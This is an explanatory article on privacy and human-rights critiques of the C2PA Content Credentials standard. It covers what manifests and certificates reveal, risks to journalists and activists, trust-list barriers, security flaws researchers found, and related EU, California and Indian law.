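# Privacy and human-rights critiques of the C2PA content provenance standard

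## What does a C2PA credential record, and who can read it?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that publishes a free technical standard, also called C2PA, for recording where a digital file came from and what people or software have done to it since. The standard covers images, video, audio and documents, and its records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

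Photographs have long carried metadata such as the date, the camera model and often the location, but anyone with free software can change it without leaving a trace. In its technical specification, C2PA also cites the growing power of editing tools and the spread of content on platforms with the wrong attribution or out of context. In response, the coalition designed a signed record that creators can choose to attach to a file and that reveals later tampering. It does not detect AI-generated images, though people sometimes say it does.

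The main critics are WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that also takes part in C2PA's work, and the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. WITNESS makes its case in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026), and the World Privacy Forum in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. They fear that the records could expose journalists and activists and be used for surveillance, and that files without a record will come to look suspect.

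How real those dangers are depends on what a record contains and who can read it. A single photograph that passes from a phone to a newsroom to a social platform uses most of the C2PA system.

### On the phone

Suppose a phone that supports C2PA takes a picture of a protest. Its camera software acts as the claim generator, which assembles a manifest, a signed package of statements, called assertions, about the file. In C2PA's own example of a camera photograph, one assertion contains details of the camera and its GPS position, another contains a thumbnail of the picture, and another contains a cryptographic hash. Since version 2.1 of the standard, an ordinary manifest must also include an actions assertion, which here would record that the file is new and came from a camera, not from an AI model.

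A hash is a fixed-length string that a formula computes from the bytes of a file. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. C2PA calls this hash the hard binding because it ties the manifest to one version of the file.

The software then computes a hash of each assertion, lists these hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. This makes tampering detectable. Retouching the picture breaks the hard binding. If someone changes the GPS position instead, the picture's hash still matches, but the altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Replacing that hash invalidates the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

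The manifest contains a signing certificate that links the signing key to its holder. It is an X.509 certificate, the type web browsers use for secure sites. Since version 2.0, the holder has normally been a product, such as a camera or an editing program, rather than a person. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the maker must put the product through C2PA's certification scheme, the Conformance Program, before an approved certificate authority will issue a certificate. A field in the certificate records how much scrutiny the product passed.

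The phone can sign without an internet connection, but it usually needs one to get a trusted time-stamp, in which an outside authority confirms that the manifest existed at a given moment. C2PA writes in its specification that the manifest in its example "would remain valid indefinitely". But in a paper answering common criticisms, C2PA (2025) concedes that a manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires. A later tool can add the time-stamp, but only before that date.

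### In the newsroom

The photographer sends the file to a newspaper, where an editor crops it and darkens the corners. C2PA uses a nearly identical example in its guidance for implementers. The editing program writes a second manifest, whose actions assertion records that the file was opened, cropped and darkened. An ingredient assertion identifies the original photograph as the parent of the new one. Because the pixels have changed, the program computes a new hard binding and signs the new claim under its own certificate. The phone's manifest stays in the file alongside the new one.

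When the program adds the original as an ingredient, it must also check the phone's manifest and record the result in its own. A reader who later receives the cropped picture cannot recompute the original hash without the original bytes. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer for version 2.4 that the reader depends on the newsroom software's report for that earlier stage. The chain may also have gaps. If the editor had cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support, no manifest would record the crop, and C2PA treats whoever signs next as implicitly vouching for it.

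Older manifests can preserve what an edit removed. If a crop removes a bystander from the published picture, the phone's thumbnail may still show her because it predates the crop. The editor can redact the thumbnail or the location by deleting that assertion from the phone's manifest. The new manifest must then note the removal, and the label of the missing assertion discloses what type of information it held. C2PA forbids redacting actions or hard bindings.

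Neither manifest needs to name a person. To put its name on the picture, a newspaper can add an identity assertion, an optional statement that ties a named person or organisation to the file. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) defines this assertion outside the core standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, recommends that publishers have the tool sign the manifest and sign the identity assertion themselves with a second certificate.

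The table sets out an illustrative record for the photograph after both steps.

| Field | Content in this example | Required by the standard? | Names a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Created by a camera; later opened, cropped, darkened | Yes | No |
| Hard binding | Hash of the file | Yes | No |
| Signer | The camera software, then the editing program | Yes, in the signature | Normally a product or company |
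| Earlier version | The uncropped original, as parent | Yes, for an edit of an existing file | No |
| Time of capture | 14:32 on 6 June 2026 | No | No |
| Location | GPS coordinates of the protest | No | No |
| Device | Make, model and lens | No | No |
| Thumbnail | Small copy of the picture | No | No, but it may show faces |
| Trusted time-stamp | Date from an outside authority | No | No |
| Soft binding | Watermark or fingerprint | No | No |
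| Identity assertion | The newspaper, or the photographer | No | Yes, a person or an organisation |

C2PA points out that only two of its twenty standard assertions, the actions and the hard binding, are required in every manifest. The rest are optional for manufacturers, but that does not guarantee photographers a choice about including them. C2PA's specification strongly encourages implementers to let creators control what is recorded but does not require it, and the World Privacy Forum warns that products could override the privacy guidance.

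### On the social platform

The newspaper posts the picture. Many platforms resize and recompress what users upload, which changes the bytes and breaks the hard binding, and they often strip out the manifest. C2PA's remedy is a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is an identifier hidden in the pixels. A fingerprint is a summary that software computes from the look of the picture, so that near copies still match. Software can use either one to find a copy of the manifest in an external database, called a manifest repository, if somebody stored one there.

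C2PA's guidance describes a news reader, Charlie, making such a search. He right-clicks on a picture that has lost its record, and a browser plug-in computes the soft binding and sends it to a look-up service run by a group of news organisations. The service returns matching pictures, which Charlie compares with his own by eye before opening the manifest. He has to check them because fingerprints find near matches. IPTC cautions that watermarks and fingerprints both produce false matches and miss real ones.

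C2PA does not run a central repository of manifests. It describes repository operators as separate bodies that may set their own policies on user privacy. Software can query a repository by sending either the whole picture or only the picture's identifier. In non-binding guidance, C2PA recommends that operators let creators redact or remove their manifests, or decide which ones the public may search.

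### What "valid" and "trusted" mean

A validator, the software that checks a credential, starts with the manifest's structure. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the prescribed format. It is valid if its hashes and signature also check out and its certificate was in force at the time of signing. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list, C2PA's list of approved certificate authorities. The open-source C2PA library reports one of three results, which Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState* lists as invalid, valid and trusted. A manifest that is not well-formed counts as invalid. The validator separately compares the hard binding with the file to check that the record belongs to the picture.

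A valid credential counts as trusted only if its signer is recognized through a trust list, which is why critics care so much about who can get onto the list. Anybody can generate a certificate at home and sign a manifest with it, but a validator will then find the signature valid and the signer unknown. Validators may also use their own lists. C2PA now regards credentials from cameras certified under an older interim list as legacy.

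Even a trusted credential shows only that a particular signer signed the record and that the record and the file are intact. C2PA states in its explainer that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is accurate or factual. A false caption can attribute a genuine photograph to the wrong war, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen displaying a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect photographed screens by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional.

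Security researchers and C2PA also disagree about how far the signature itself can be trusted. C2PA maintains in its FAQs that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards. This is a fair description of forging a signature without the key, but it does not cover a stolen key or a product that signs something it should not. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper by security researchers, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA reported in September 2024 that version 2.1 had dealt with all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, but those fixes cannot fully answer a white paper from April 2026.

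### The label and the full record

Readers see very little of this. Most websites display nothing unless the visitor has installed a browser plug-in. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin in the corner of a picture, and clicking it shows some details, including the tool and the certificate's owner. To see the complete provenance record, a person has to load the signed file into a validator, such as IPTC's.

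Software that handles the file can read much more. The signature protects the record against alteration but does not conceal it, and the standard assertions are readable by default. C2PA advises implementers who want secrecy to define their own encrypted assertion under a new label. Without that step, the newsroom's content system, the platform that receives the upload and anyone who downloads the original can all read the location and time of capture, if the phone recorded them. People who discuss C2PA as a "labelling" scheme tend to overlook this machine-readable layer, but the World Privacy Forum gives it particular weight and says that any system that has adopted C2PA can read it.

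LinkedIn has access to the whole manifest and reads it to draw the pin, but it shows viewers only a summary. The image it displays no longer contains the manifest, so users cannot check that copy in a validator.

### Versions and adoption

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image verification company Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021. C2PA's *News* page dates the release of version 1.0 to 26 January 2022. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, changed the standard's approach by removing named people from the core and introducing a trust list for hardware and software. Version 2.3 added live video and plain text in December 2025. By July 2026, IPTC was linking to version 2.4 as the current specification. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

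C2PA has also sought adoption by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 22144. The draft is on a fast track and will be published if the vote is positive, according to a notice from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, titled *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. In January 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information* entry listed the draft in the enquiry phase, when member bodies examine it. The project page of the German standards body DIN, *Authenticity of information*, lists no text later than a draft from that month, and there is no sign yet of a published standard.

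IPTC's July 2026 survey of products that support C2PA includes Google's Pixel phones and cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, mostly expensive models. Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches credentials to images that its owner has edited with AI. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach them to the output of their AI generators. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on British government material in October 2026.

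In February 2026 C2PA claimed more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. That figure presumably includes the wider community around the standard, since IPTC puts C2PA's own membership at a little over 400. Neither number measures how often readers encounter a credential. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* monitor of news sites gives a small indication, listing 15 images with manifests. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. Thirteen passed validation. No camera or phone maker is among the signers, although Adobe may have signed some images after a camera had already signed them.

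## How can a credential expose a journalist, an activist or a viewer?

Most of the case that Content Credentials threaten privacy comes from two studies. One is a September 2025 World Privacy Forum report by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon. They used C2PA's specifications, public discussions among its developers, and interviews with people who had built or tested C2PA products. They found that commercial and government identity systems can connect to C2PA records, and that the rules for removing sensitive data have limits. Their research ended in June 2025, so they did not review the Conformance Program, which opened that month.

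The WITNESS report, led by Jacobo Castellanos and launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026, centers on seven invented scenarios in which credentials work against the people who make or check footage. WITNESS says that about thirty experts reviewed the report. WITNESS also published a technical research paper alongside it, according to the launch notice, *Trustworthy by Design*. Mike Masnick reproduces long passages of the report in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). The scenarios show that people could come to harm. Expert reviewers can catch a scenario that the technology would not allow, but they cannot establish how often such harm occurs.

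### A name attached by default

In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses production software with C2PA support because her international distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, using the CAWG identity assertion. She could switch this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened and is worded for people who know the C2PA specifications.

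For most of the year, the setting that attaches her name to her files does no harm. Then she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. Because the file carries her name, the organisation now knows who she is, and if it publishes the file intact, the managers can find out too.

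The core standard does not require a person's name. In slides on its harms modelling, WITNESS cites C2PA's guiding principle that the specifications must not require anyone's identity and may include it only as an option. Earlier versions had a place for names, but in version 2.0 C2PA removed "identified humans" from assertion metadata and deleted the field that listed the actors behind an edit. C2PA (2024) summed up the new approach as "The How not the Who" in slides from August of that year.

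C2PA separated names from its core partly out of concern for creators at risk. A more technical reason was that the older method of naming an author did not securely bind the name to the file, according to slides from Trust over IP (2024), a digital identity group. C2PA also wanted its core to focus on what a machine could attest.

Demand for names in credentials continued after version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) formed a month later, partly to provide a new place for identity information, and its *Identity Assertion* (2024) followed in September. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* of a discussion on the subject gives the supporters' argument that letting creators verifiably say who they are is "essential for restoring trust online". According to the World Privacy Forum, some media brands and news outlets also believe that the identity of the brand,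 company or creator is the most important sign of trustworthiness in the record.

CAWG's design allows intermediaries, called identity claims aggregators, to verify who someone is. An aggregator collects proofs of identity from sources such as social media sites and identity verification companies, verifies each one, and stores the results or keeps access to them. Acceptable proofs include driving licences, professional credentials, social media accounts and digital wallets. When the person later makes a file, the aggregator issues a credential for that file alone, stating the verified identities and when they were checked. The authoring tool then puts the credential in the manifest.

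An aggregator can attach several of these identities to one file, so a careless export could connect a photographer's legal name to her pseudonymous account. The aggregator would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to know which accounts belong to the same person.

In one of CAWG's examples, a fictional human rights defender redacts the identity assertion. That option does not help the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, who doesn't know there is anything to redact. Her safety depends on the software company's default. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* that Adobe and Meta generally ask creators to opt in, so they use safer defaults than the imaginary company does. But C2PA only encourages vendors to give creators control, and a vendor could still ship the default in the scenario.

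### Details that nobody noticed

A record that contains no name can still reveal the place, the time and the equipment used. Some cameras also add a depth map, which describes the scene in three dimensions. An election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned of "persecution through metadata", because the record can identify a specific smartphone and its owner.

C2PA tries to address these risks through consent. In its user experience guidance, it tells companies to disclose what their products collect and to obtain "clear acknowledgement of creator consent" before a product starts accumulating data. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA cannot enforce this guidance. Practice already varies. Goldman reports that TikTok opts its users in automatically, and Lynch and Hanna (2025) write in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel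 10 camera attaches credentials to every JPEG photograph.

Automatic credentials are dangerous when they include sensitive fields that the user never sees. A credential that records only that a video came from an AI tool is harmless to most people, and Goldman does not report that TikTok adds names or locations.

Masnick acknowledges that ordinary photo metadata already causes this problem, because many people don't know how much their pictures reveal. C2PA makes it worse in two ways. First, a signed location tag is much harder to disown than an ordinary one, which a photographer can plausibly say somebody altered. Second, C2PA recommends that software copy supported metadata into the signed manifest where the signer can vouch for it, so someone who deletes the location from the ordinary metadata may leave the signed copy behind.

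### Redacted details that come back

Suppose the newspaper deletes the GPS position from the protest photograph before publishing it. The editing program removes the assertion that contains it or overwrites the assertion's contents with zeros. If one assertion contains both the location and the camera details, the editor has to delete the whole assertion and can then add a new one with only the camera details.

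The deletion affects only the newspaper's copy. The photographer's app may already have stored the phone's manifest in a repository and hidden a watermark in the pixels. Anyone who downloads the published picture could then recover the location:

1. Software reads the watermark, assuming that it survived the editing.
2. It sends the identifier to the repository.
3. The repository returns the phone's original manifest, with the GPS position still in it and the signature intact.

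The look-up that restores records stripped by platforms can also restore information that an editor removed on purpose. C2PA concedes in its harms modelling that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

The attack requires a repository that holds the old manifest and lets strangers search it. Few repositories existed when the World Privacy Forum did its research, but one large content delivery network (a company that stores and serves files for websites) was automatically keeping all transformed images that carried C2PA data. Even if a repository's operator followed C2PA's advice and let creators withdraw their manifests, the photographer would still need to know who had a copy.

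C2PA forbids the redaction of actions, even in the newspaper's own copy, because they are "essential information in understanding the history of an asset". Without that rule, someone could add a weapon to a photograph and hide the edit by deleting its record. But the rule also causes a problem for people who edit to protect others. If an editor blurs a witness's face and the software records the edit, a hostile reader learns that somebody altered the picture and may guess why. The editor can avoid this by publishing without any manifest, but then the picture loses its proof of origin.

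### Linking one file to another

Records that each reveal little may expose someone when combined. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's example of an activist photographer whose published pictures each contain a place and a time. A government that collected months of these records from a manifest store could map her movements without obtaining a sensitive file. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also lists the misuse of repositories to track content as a possible harm.

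WITNESS's scenario about war crimes is harder to guard against because the people exposed have taken precautions. A human rights organisation sends staff to document atrocities and keeps its name out of their footage. In safer regions it signs its work openly, as tribunals and monitoring bodies expect, so its public archive shows which software it uses. The conflict-zone footage goes to a monitoring body and enters a semi-public record, carrying the same software's mark. A state actor searches an index of C2PA manifests, finds the match, and combines it with what it already knows about who works in the area.

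C2PA credentials identify the tool by design. Each manifest must name the tool that made it, and may also give the tool's version and the operating system. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, describe the signing certificate as providing "evidence of the tool used". C2PA kept information about tools in the core standard when it removed information about people.

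The fewer people use a tool, the more a credential that names it narrows down who shot the footage. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 4,000 people worldwide use a specialist documentation app and that 2 percent of them, or 80 people, are in the conflict region. If a tenth of those were filming in the relevant month, 8 remain, and if half of those 8 had the same version of the app, 4 remain. If three of the four work for one organisation, and all four are equally likely to have shot the footage, there is a three in four chance that it came from that organisation. The same percentages applied to a phone camera with 20 million users would leave 20,000 people.

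Wider adoption would therefore protect people who use common tools, but it would also give anyone indexing manifests far more to search. The organisation could use one tool for its public archive and another in the field, or strip the manifests before submitting the footage. It would have to foresee the problem to do either, and stripping the manifests would remove evidence that a tribunal might want.

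### What the certificate gives away

The signing certificate can link files more precisely than the name of a tool can. Two files with the same certificate can be traced only to the same product if a company signs every customer's work with one certificate, but to the same phone or user if each has its own. Somebody could then connect a picture that a photographer posted under her own name with one she posted anonymously.

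Christian Paquin explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (March 2026) that a certificate authority can always recognise an X.509 certificate that it issued to a particular device or user. He gives the example of a whistleblower who records incriminating conversations and signs them with a corporate credential, which the employer can trace because it issued the credential. Version 2.0 of the standard took names out of the core specification, but it also left signers fewer options by restricting signing to X.509 certificates.

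Paquin compares four ways to protect signers. The simplest is a certificate that the signer makes herself, which works as a lasting pseudonym. It would suit an artist who wants people to recognise her work without learning her name, but it cannot prove that a signer belongs to a news agency. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* presents self-signing as a way for people who cannot obtain an ordinary certificate to take part. Another approach is to use a new certificate for every file, so that the certificates don't link one file to another.

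The stronger options rely on newer cryptography. With BBS signatures, an issuer signs a credential containing several facts about its holder. For each file, the holder derives a separate proof that reveals only the facts she chooses, such as her agency. Even the issuer cannot trace this proof back to her. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. To use one, the holder signs with a normal X.509 certificate, and software then replaces the identifying parts with a proof that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority. Paquin has built prototypes of both approaches.

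| Method | Can a reader link two files? | Can the issuer recognise the signer's certificate? | Does it work with C2PA today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made pseudonymous certificate | Yes | No outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over X.509 | No | No | Partly: existing validators cannot read the result |

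All four protect only the signature. A GPS position or a reflection in a window would still identify the photographer, and proof of membership in an agency does little to hide the photographer's identity if the agency has only two people in the country.

Google has adopted the one-use method for the Pixel 10, so each key and certificate signs only one image. To obtain certificates, the phone uses its security hardware to prove that it is a genuine device running a genuine camera app, and the user does not have to log in to an account. Lynch and Hanna conclude that no one else, including Google, could use the credentials to link a user's images to her or to one another.

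The design largely supports that conclusion for anyone other than Google, at least as far as the certificates are concerned, but for Google it depends on the company following its own policy. Google is the certificate authority and, by Paquin's analysis, can recognise every certificate it issues. The anonymous hardware check and a strict policy against logging IP addresses and similar information prevent it from connecting those certificates to a user. Google can change the policy, a government might order it to start keeping logs, and users cannot check whether it follows the policy.

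### Records on other people's servers

When software signs a file, it may contact outside services to request a trusted time-stamp, check whether a certificate is still valid, or upload the manifest to a repository. WITNESS warns that each contact can create a log entry linking a device, a place and a time to a specific piece of content, without the creator's knowledge.

A time-stamp can expose a photographer even if the time-stamping service never sees the photograph. To get one under C2PA's rules, the software sends the service a hash computed from the signature. The service can also see the time and the IP address of the request. Once the photograph is public with its manifest, anyone can compute the same hash. Police who obtained the service's logs could search for that hash and find the IP address. The address would be the newspaper's if the photographer had signed from the newsroom,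 but it might identify her if she had signed from her home connection.

The Pixel 10 avoids this trace because it has its own time-stamping authority, which uses a secure clock inside the phone and works offline. Google presents the feature as a help to photographers with no signal, but it also keeps the time of each picture from outside time-stamping services. On other devices, a photographer can decline the time-stamp, but the credential then expires with its certificate.

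Viewers can also leave traces. If a validator runs on a remote server, checking a suspicious picture sends that server a request, and its log may show who checked what, from where and when. Police could use that log in a country that punishes people for following a protest. WITNESS objects that the specifications contain no consent mechanism, opt-out or disclosure requirement for these records. C2PA's guidance on consent does not address this problem because it covers only the creators of content.

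A manifest can also refer to data stored elsewhere, which an application fetches only when needed. C2PA recommends an encrypted connection for this but permits an unencrypted one. Without encryption, an internet provider could see exactly what a reader had requested.

Much of this exposure depends on how a company builds its validator. When the manifest is inside the file, software on the reader's computer can check the hashes and the signature without sending the picture anywhere. But if a platform has stripped the manifest from a copy, a reader who wants to check that copy has to request the manifest from a repository.

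## Who could be shut out, or forced to identify themselves?

A photographer who publishes without a credential avoids most of these risks, but only if nobody treats the missing credential as a reason to doubt her picture.

### When a missing credential counts against a file

The World Privacy Forum reproduces an example from C2PA's user experience guidance in which viewers see an "untrusted edit" and a step marked "invalid". The guidance uses this display both when someone has maliciously altered a record and when the signer is not trusted, so a small news site that signs honest footage with its own certificate could get the same warning as a forger. One early adopter shows viewers a credential only if the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the trust list.

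C2PA and some of its supporters disagree about how to treat files that lack C2PA metadata. In its harms modelling, C2PA states that missing metadata does not make content untrustworthy, and that some creators will have "legitimate reasons" to avoid its tools. But IPTC hopes that missing metadata will one day be enough on its own to warn people that a file may not deserve trust. C2PA cannot make platforms or readers follow its interpretation.

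A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when a larger share of genuine pictures have credentials. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, none of the fakes has a credential. If 5 percent of the genuine pictures have credentials, a picture without one has a 9.5 percent chance of being fake, barely above the 9.1 percent for the whole set. If 90 percent have them, the chance rises to 50 percent. Suspicion would then be reasonable for the average picture without a credential, but unfair to a group that cannot use the tools at all, because all of its pictures would lack credentials, whether genuine or fake.

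### Who is likeliest to go without

C2PA expects claim generators not to run in pirated software, and it warns that some companies may limit their tools to newer devices or operating systems. The World Privacy Forum found that one camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, under a separate upgrade licence.

The Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections, met similar obstacles when it tested credentials in 2024. Ingo Boltz, who supported its mission in Venezuela, describes the pilot in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*. The team ruled out dedicated cameras as too expensive and compared two phone apps, a commercial one and a free, open-source one from the human rights sector. Microsoft's and Adobe's checking sites did not recognise the free app's certificate, so they warned that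 its credentials had an "unknown" origin.

Boltz writes that such inconsistent results would likely have confused viewers and caused distrust, though he reports no test of viewers' reactions. The warnings did appear, and they affected the app that came from human rights work. Sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal also stripped its credential, even if the credential was a recognised one.

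Jacobo Castellanos, in an article listed on WITNESS's *C2PA* page, expects that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance. The people who make it could lose credibility and money. C2PA lists price discrimination among the possible harms, since buyers of journalism may pay less for work without credentials. In court, credentials could help rebut a false claim that real footage of an abuse is a deepfake, but C2PA warns that credentials could also lead judges and jurors to expect more forensic proof from everyone.

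People who avoid credentials for their own safety can sometimes rely on a newsroom's. Because many tools do not yet support redaction well, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips every existing manifest and signs a new one containing only the details it is willing to vouch for. IPTC also quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who argues that nobody can have "both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". The cryptographic methods that Paquin has prototyped weaken that claim, because they could prove that a signer belongs to an agency without naming her. But both solutions depend on an institution, and many activists have none to support them.

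### Getting onto the trust list

Before version 2.0, software could sign on behalf of a person or an organisation without being on a trust list. Version 2.0 allowed only products to sign, which helped protect creators but stopped small outlets from signing trusted claims in their own name. C2PA concedes that the change "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals".

C2PA replies that its specifications are open and that developers can use existing software libraries in various programming languages. This makes a signing tool easier to write, but the tool still needs a recognised certificate.

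The World Privacy Forum found that, as of July 2025, C2PA had not published its criteria for the trust list or disclosed who applied them. C2PA has since answered part of that criticism. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that it used to maintain the list internally and unofficially, and says that any certificate authority can now join if it meets the requirements in C2PA's Certificate Policy. But newsrooms are not certificate authorities, and to sign trusted claims they need a product that has passed the Conformance Program.

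IPTC says a newsroom can either put its own signing tool through the certification program, as IPTC did for the images on its blog, or buy certified software and add its name with an identity assertion. The certificate for an identity assertion costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, but IPTC expects most of the expense to come from building the signing system into the newsroom's production process. It lists seven certified products that publishers could connect to their systems, but knows of only one, Trufo's, with built-in support for the signed identity assertions it recommends.

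IPTC also runs a Verified News Publishers List, which every CAWG-compliant validator must support. A publisher applies by answering a short questionnaire about its company and news output. IPTC then decides whether to admit it, without judging the quality or truth of its journalism. This lets a small publisher be recognised under its own name. But an anonymous collective or an outlet in exile might struggle to supply company details, and a volunteer group might not be able to afford the certificate.

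### Is the signal reliable enough?

If platforms or readers penalise files without credentials, the credentials need to separate genuine files from fakes. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives strong reasons to doubt that they do. Enis Golaszewski and ten co-authors, one of them at the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the Conformance Program, and applied formal methods, which use mathematical logic to look for flaws in a protocol. They concluded that C2PA fails to meet its own two security goals: detecting changes to the record and detecting changes to the protected parts of the file.

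Some of the failures they found let false information through:

- **Revoked certificates:** Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- **Dates:** The researchers replaced a picture's trusted time-stamp, and validators displayed the new date without a warning.
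- **Locations:** They changed the GPS position in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false position. The phone stores the location in a part of the file that the hash skips. C2PA allows such gaps so that people can remove sensitive details later.

Validation can also fail for honest users. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A platform that relied on Adobe's validator and penalised every file without a valid credential would have rejected Arizona's picture and accepted the fake from the Nikon.

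*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* also criticises the Conformance Program, saying it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and examines neither the source code nor how the products work. IPTC, by contrast, describes the program as vetting products against a set of security requirements.

IPTC wrote in July 2026 that recent versions of the specification had fixed the problems in early versions, and that government bodies including the US standards institute NIST had reviewed the underlying technology. This does not answer the researchers' main criticism, because they accept that the cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA combines it with time-stamps and certificates. One of the standard's drafters had earlier told the World Privacy Forum that most successful forgeries exposed faults in products rather than in the specification. That may be true of the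 Nikon camera, but the specification itself makes checks for revoked certificates optional.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

C2PA could fix the revocation problem without harming privacy. It made revocation checks optional because a live query can reveal to a certificate authority which certificate somebody is checking. The researchers prefer lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA currently forbids. A validator could download a whole list and search it privately. The researchers advise governments not to rely on C2PA in regulation until it makes this and other repairs.

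### How a government could demand names

WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) names "regulatory misuse" as one of three ways credentials could lead to harm. In the passages Techdirt reproduces, WITNESS explains that a government could make credentials a condition of distribution, require an identity assertion in each one, or link them to a national identity system. For example, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials.

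The C2PA standard permits identity assertions, and an organisation may have legitimate reasons to require them of its own staff. But a state could, without any change to the standard, issue every citizen a certificate, order platforms to reject files without one, and have validators use a trust list of its choosing. The coalition behind C2PA foresaw part of this, and the World Privacy Forum quotes its warning that governments could use citizens' certificates to "enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists".

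WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-intentioned regulator who requires C2PA credentials without understanding what they can reveal. Masnick goes further and argues that mandatory provenance makes identity requirements almost inevitable. He compares them to laws that make people prove their identity before viewing content. The labelling laws now in force do not yet support his prediction.

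Private companies can also pressure people to use C2PA. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, though no law does.

### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generative AI systems in a machine-readable form, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. They require disclosure that AI made or altered the content, but not the creator's name. The EU's general data protection law still covers any personal data in a provenance record. A voluntary code of practice gives companies guidance on how to comply but adds no legal duties, according to *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

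California offers more specific protection. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The disclosure contains the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool, which must not display "personal provenance data". An amendment passed in 2025 extends the scheme to cameras and phones made from 2028. Manufacturers will have to embed details of the device by default but let users choose whether to include them. The scheme would therefore cover pictures that journalists take without any AI.

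India's rules, in force since February 2026, require services that generate synthetic media to label it. Where technically feasible, the services must also embed permanent metadata with an identifier for the system that made the media.

None of these laws requires a file to name its creator, but a unique identifier could still lead to a person if the company logs which account produced each file and the police obtain the log.

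WITNESS supports laws of this kind and often asks for stronger ones. It objects that the EU code "merely encouraged" a fuller record of where content came from and what changed, and argues that provenance should be mandatory. WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions* includes its August 2026 support for California bill SB 1000, with an amendment to keep disclosures attached after cropping or resizing. In November 2025, WITNESS urged India to build a "rights-preserving" system on provenance technology.

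WITNESS also called for stronger privacy protections in the second draft of the EU code, and says its work on bills in California and New York covers personal data. These positions are compatible if the compulsory record covers tools and edits but not people. A law that simply required "C2PA credentials" would not guarantee this limit.

### The dispute over copyright

Some of the demand for names comes from creators. Under the AI Act, companies that train general-purpose models must respect machine-readable opt-outs from copyright holders. The European Commission is assessing which opt-out methods to recognise, and IPTC expects a final list in late 2026. One candidate is a CAWG assertion that lets a creator allow, forbid or limit a file's use for data mining and AI training.

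In October 2026, WITNESS and Digital Medusa, an internet-governance organisation, urged the Commission to reject C2PA for copyright management. They argued that C2PA's purpose was to establish provenance and authenticity, and that using it for copyright could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity, free expression and safety. C2PA (2026) clarified in January that its specification has no standard assertion for data mining or digital rights management. It considers both out of scope, although third parties can add assertions for them.

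But the World Privacy Forum found that some creators and owners want their names attached to their work at all times. DECaDE (2025), a British research centre, has developed prototypes that build on C2PA to attach ownership details and AI opt-outs to a file. The prototypes can also pay creators automatically when someone reuses their work, including for AI training. An illustrator whose pictures help train a commercial model could be paid through a lasting link to her name. The same records could also help copyright trolls, who look for infringements mainly to extract settlements. C2PA lists this among its possible harms.

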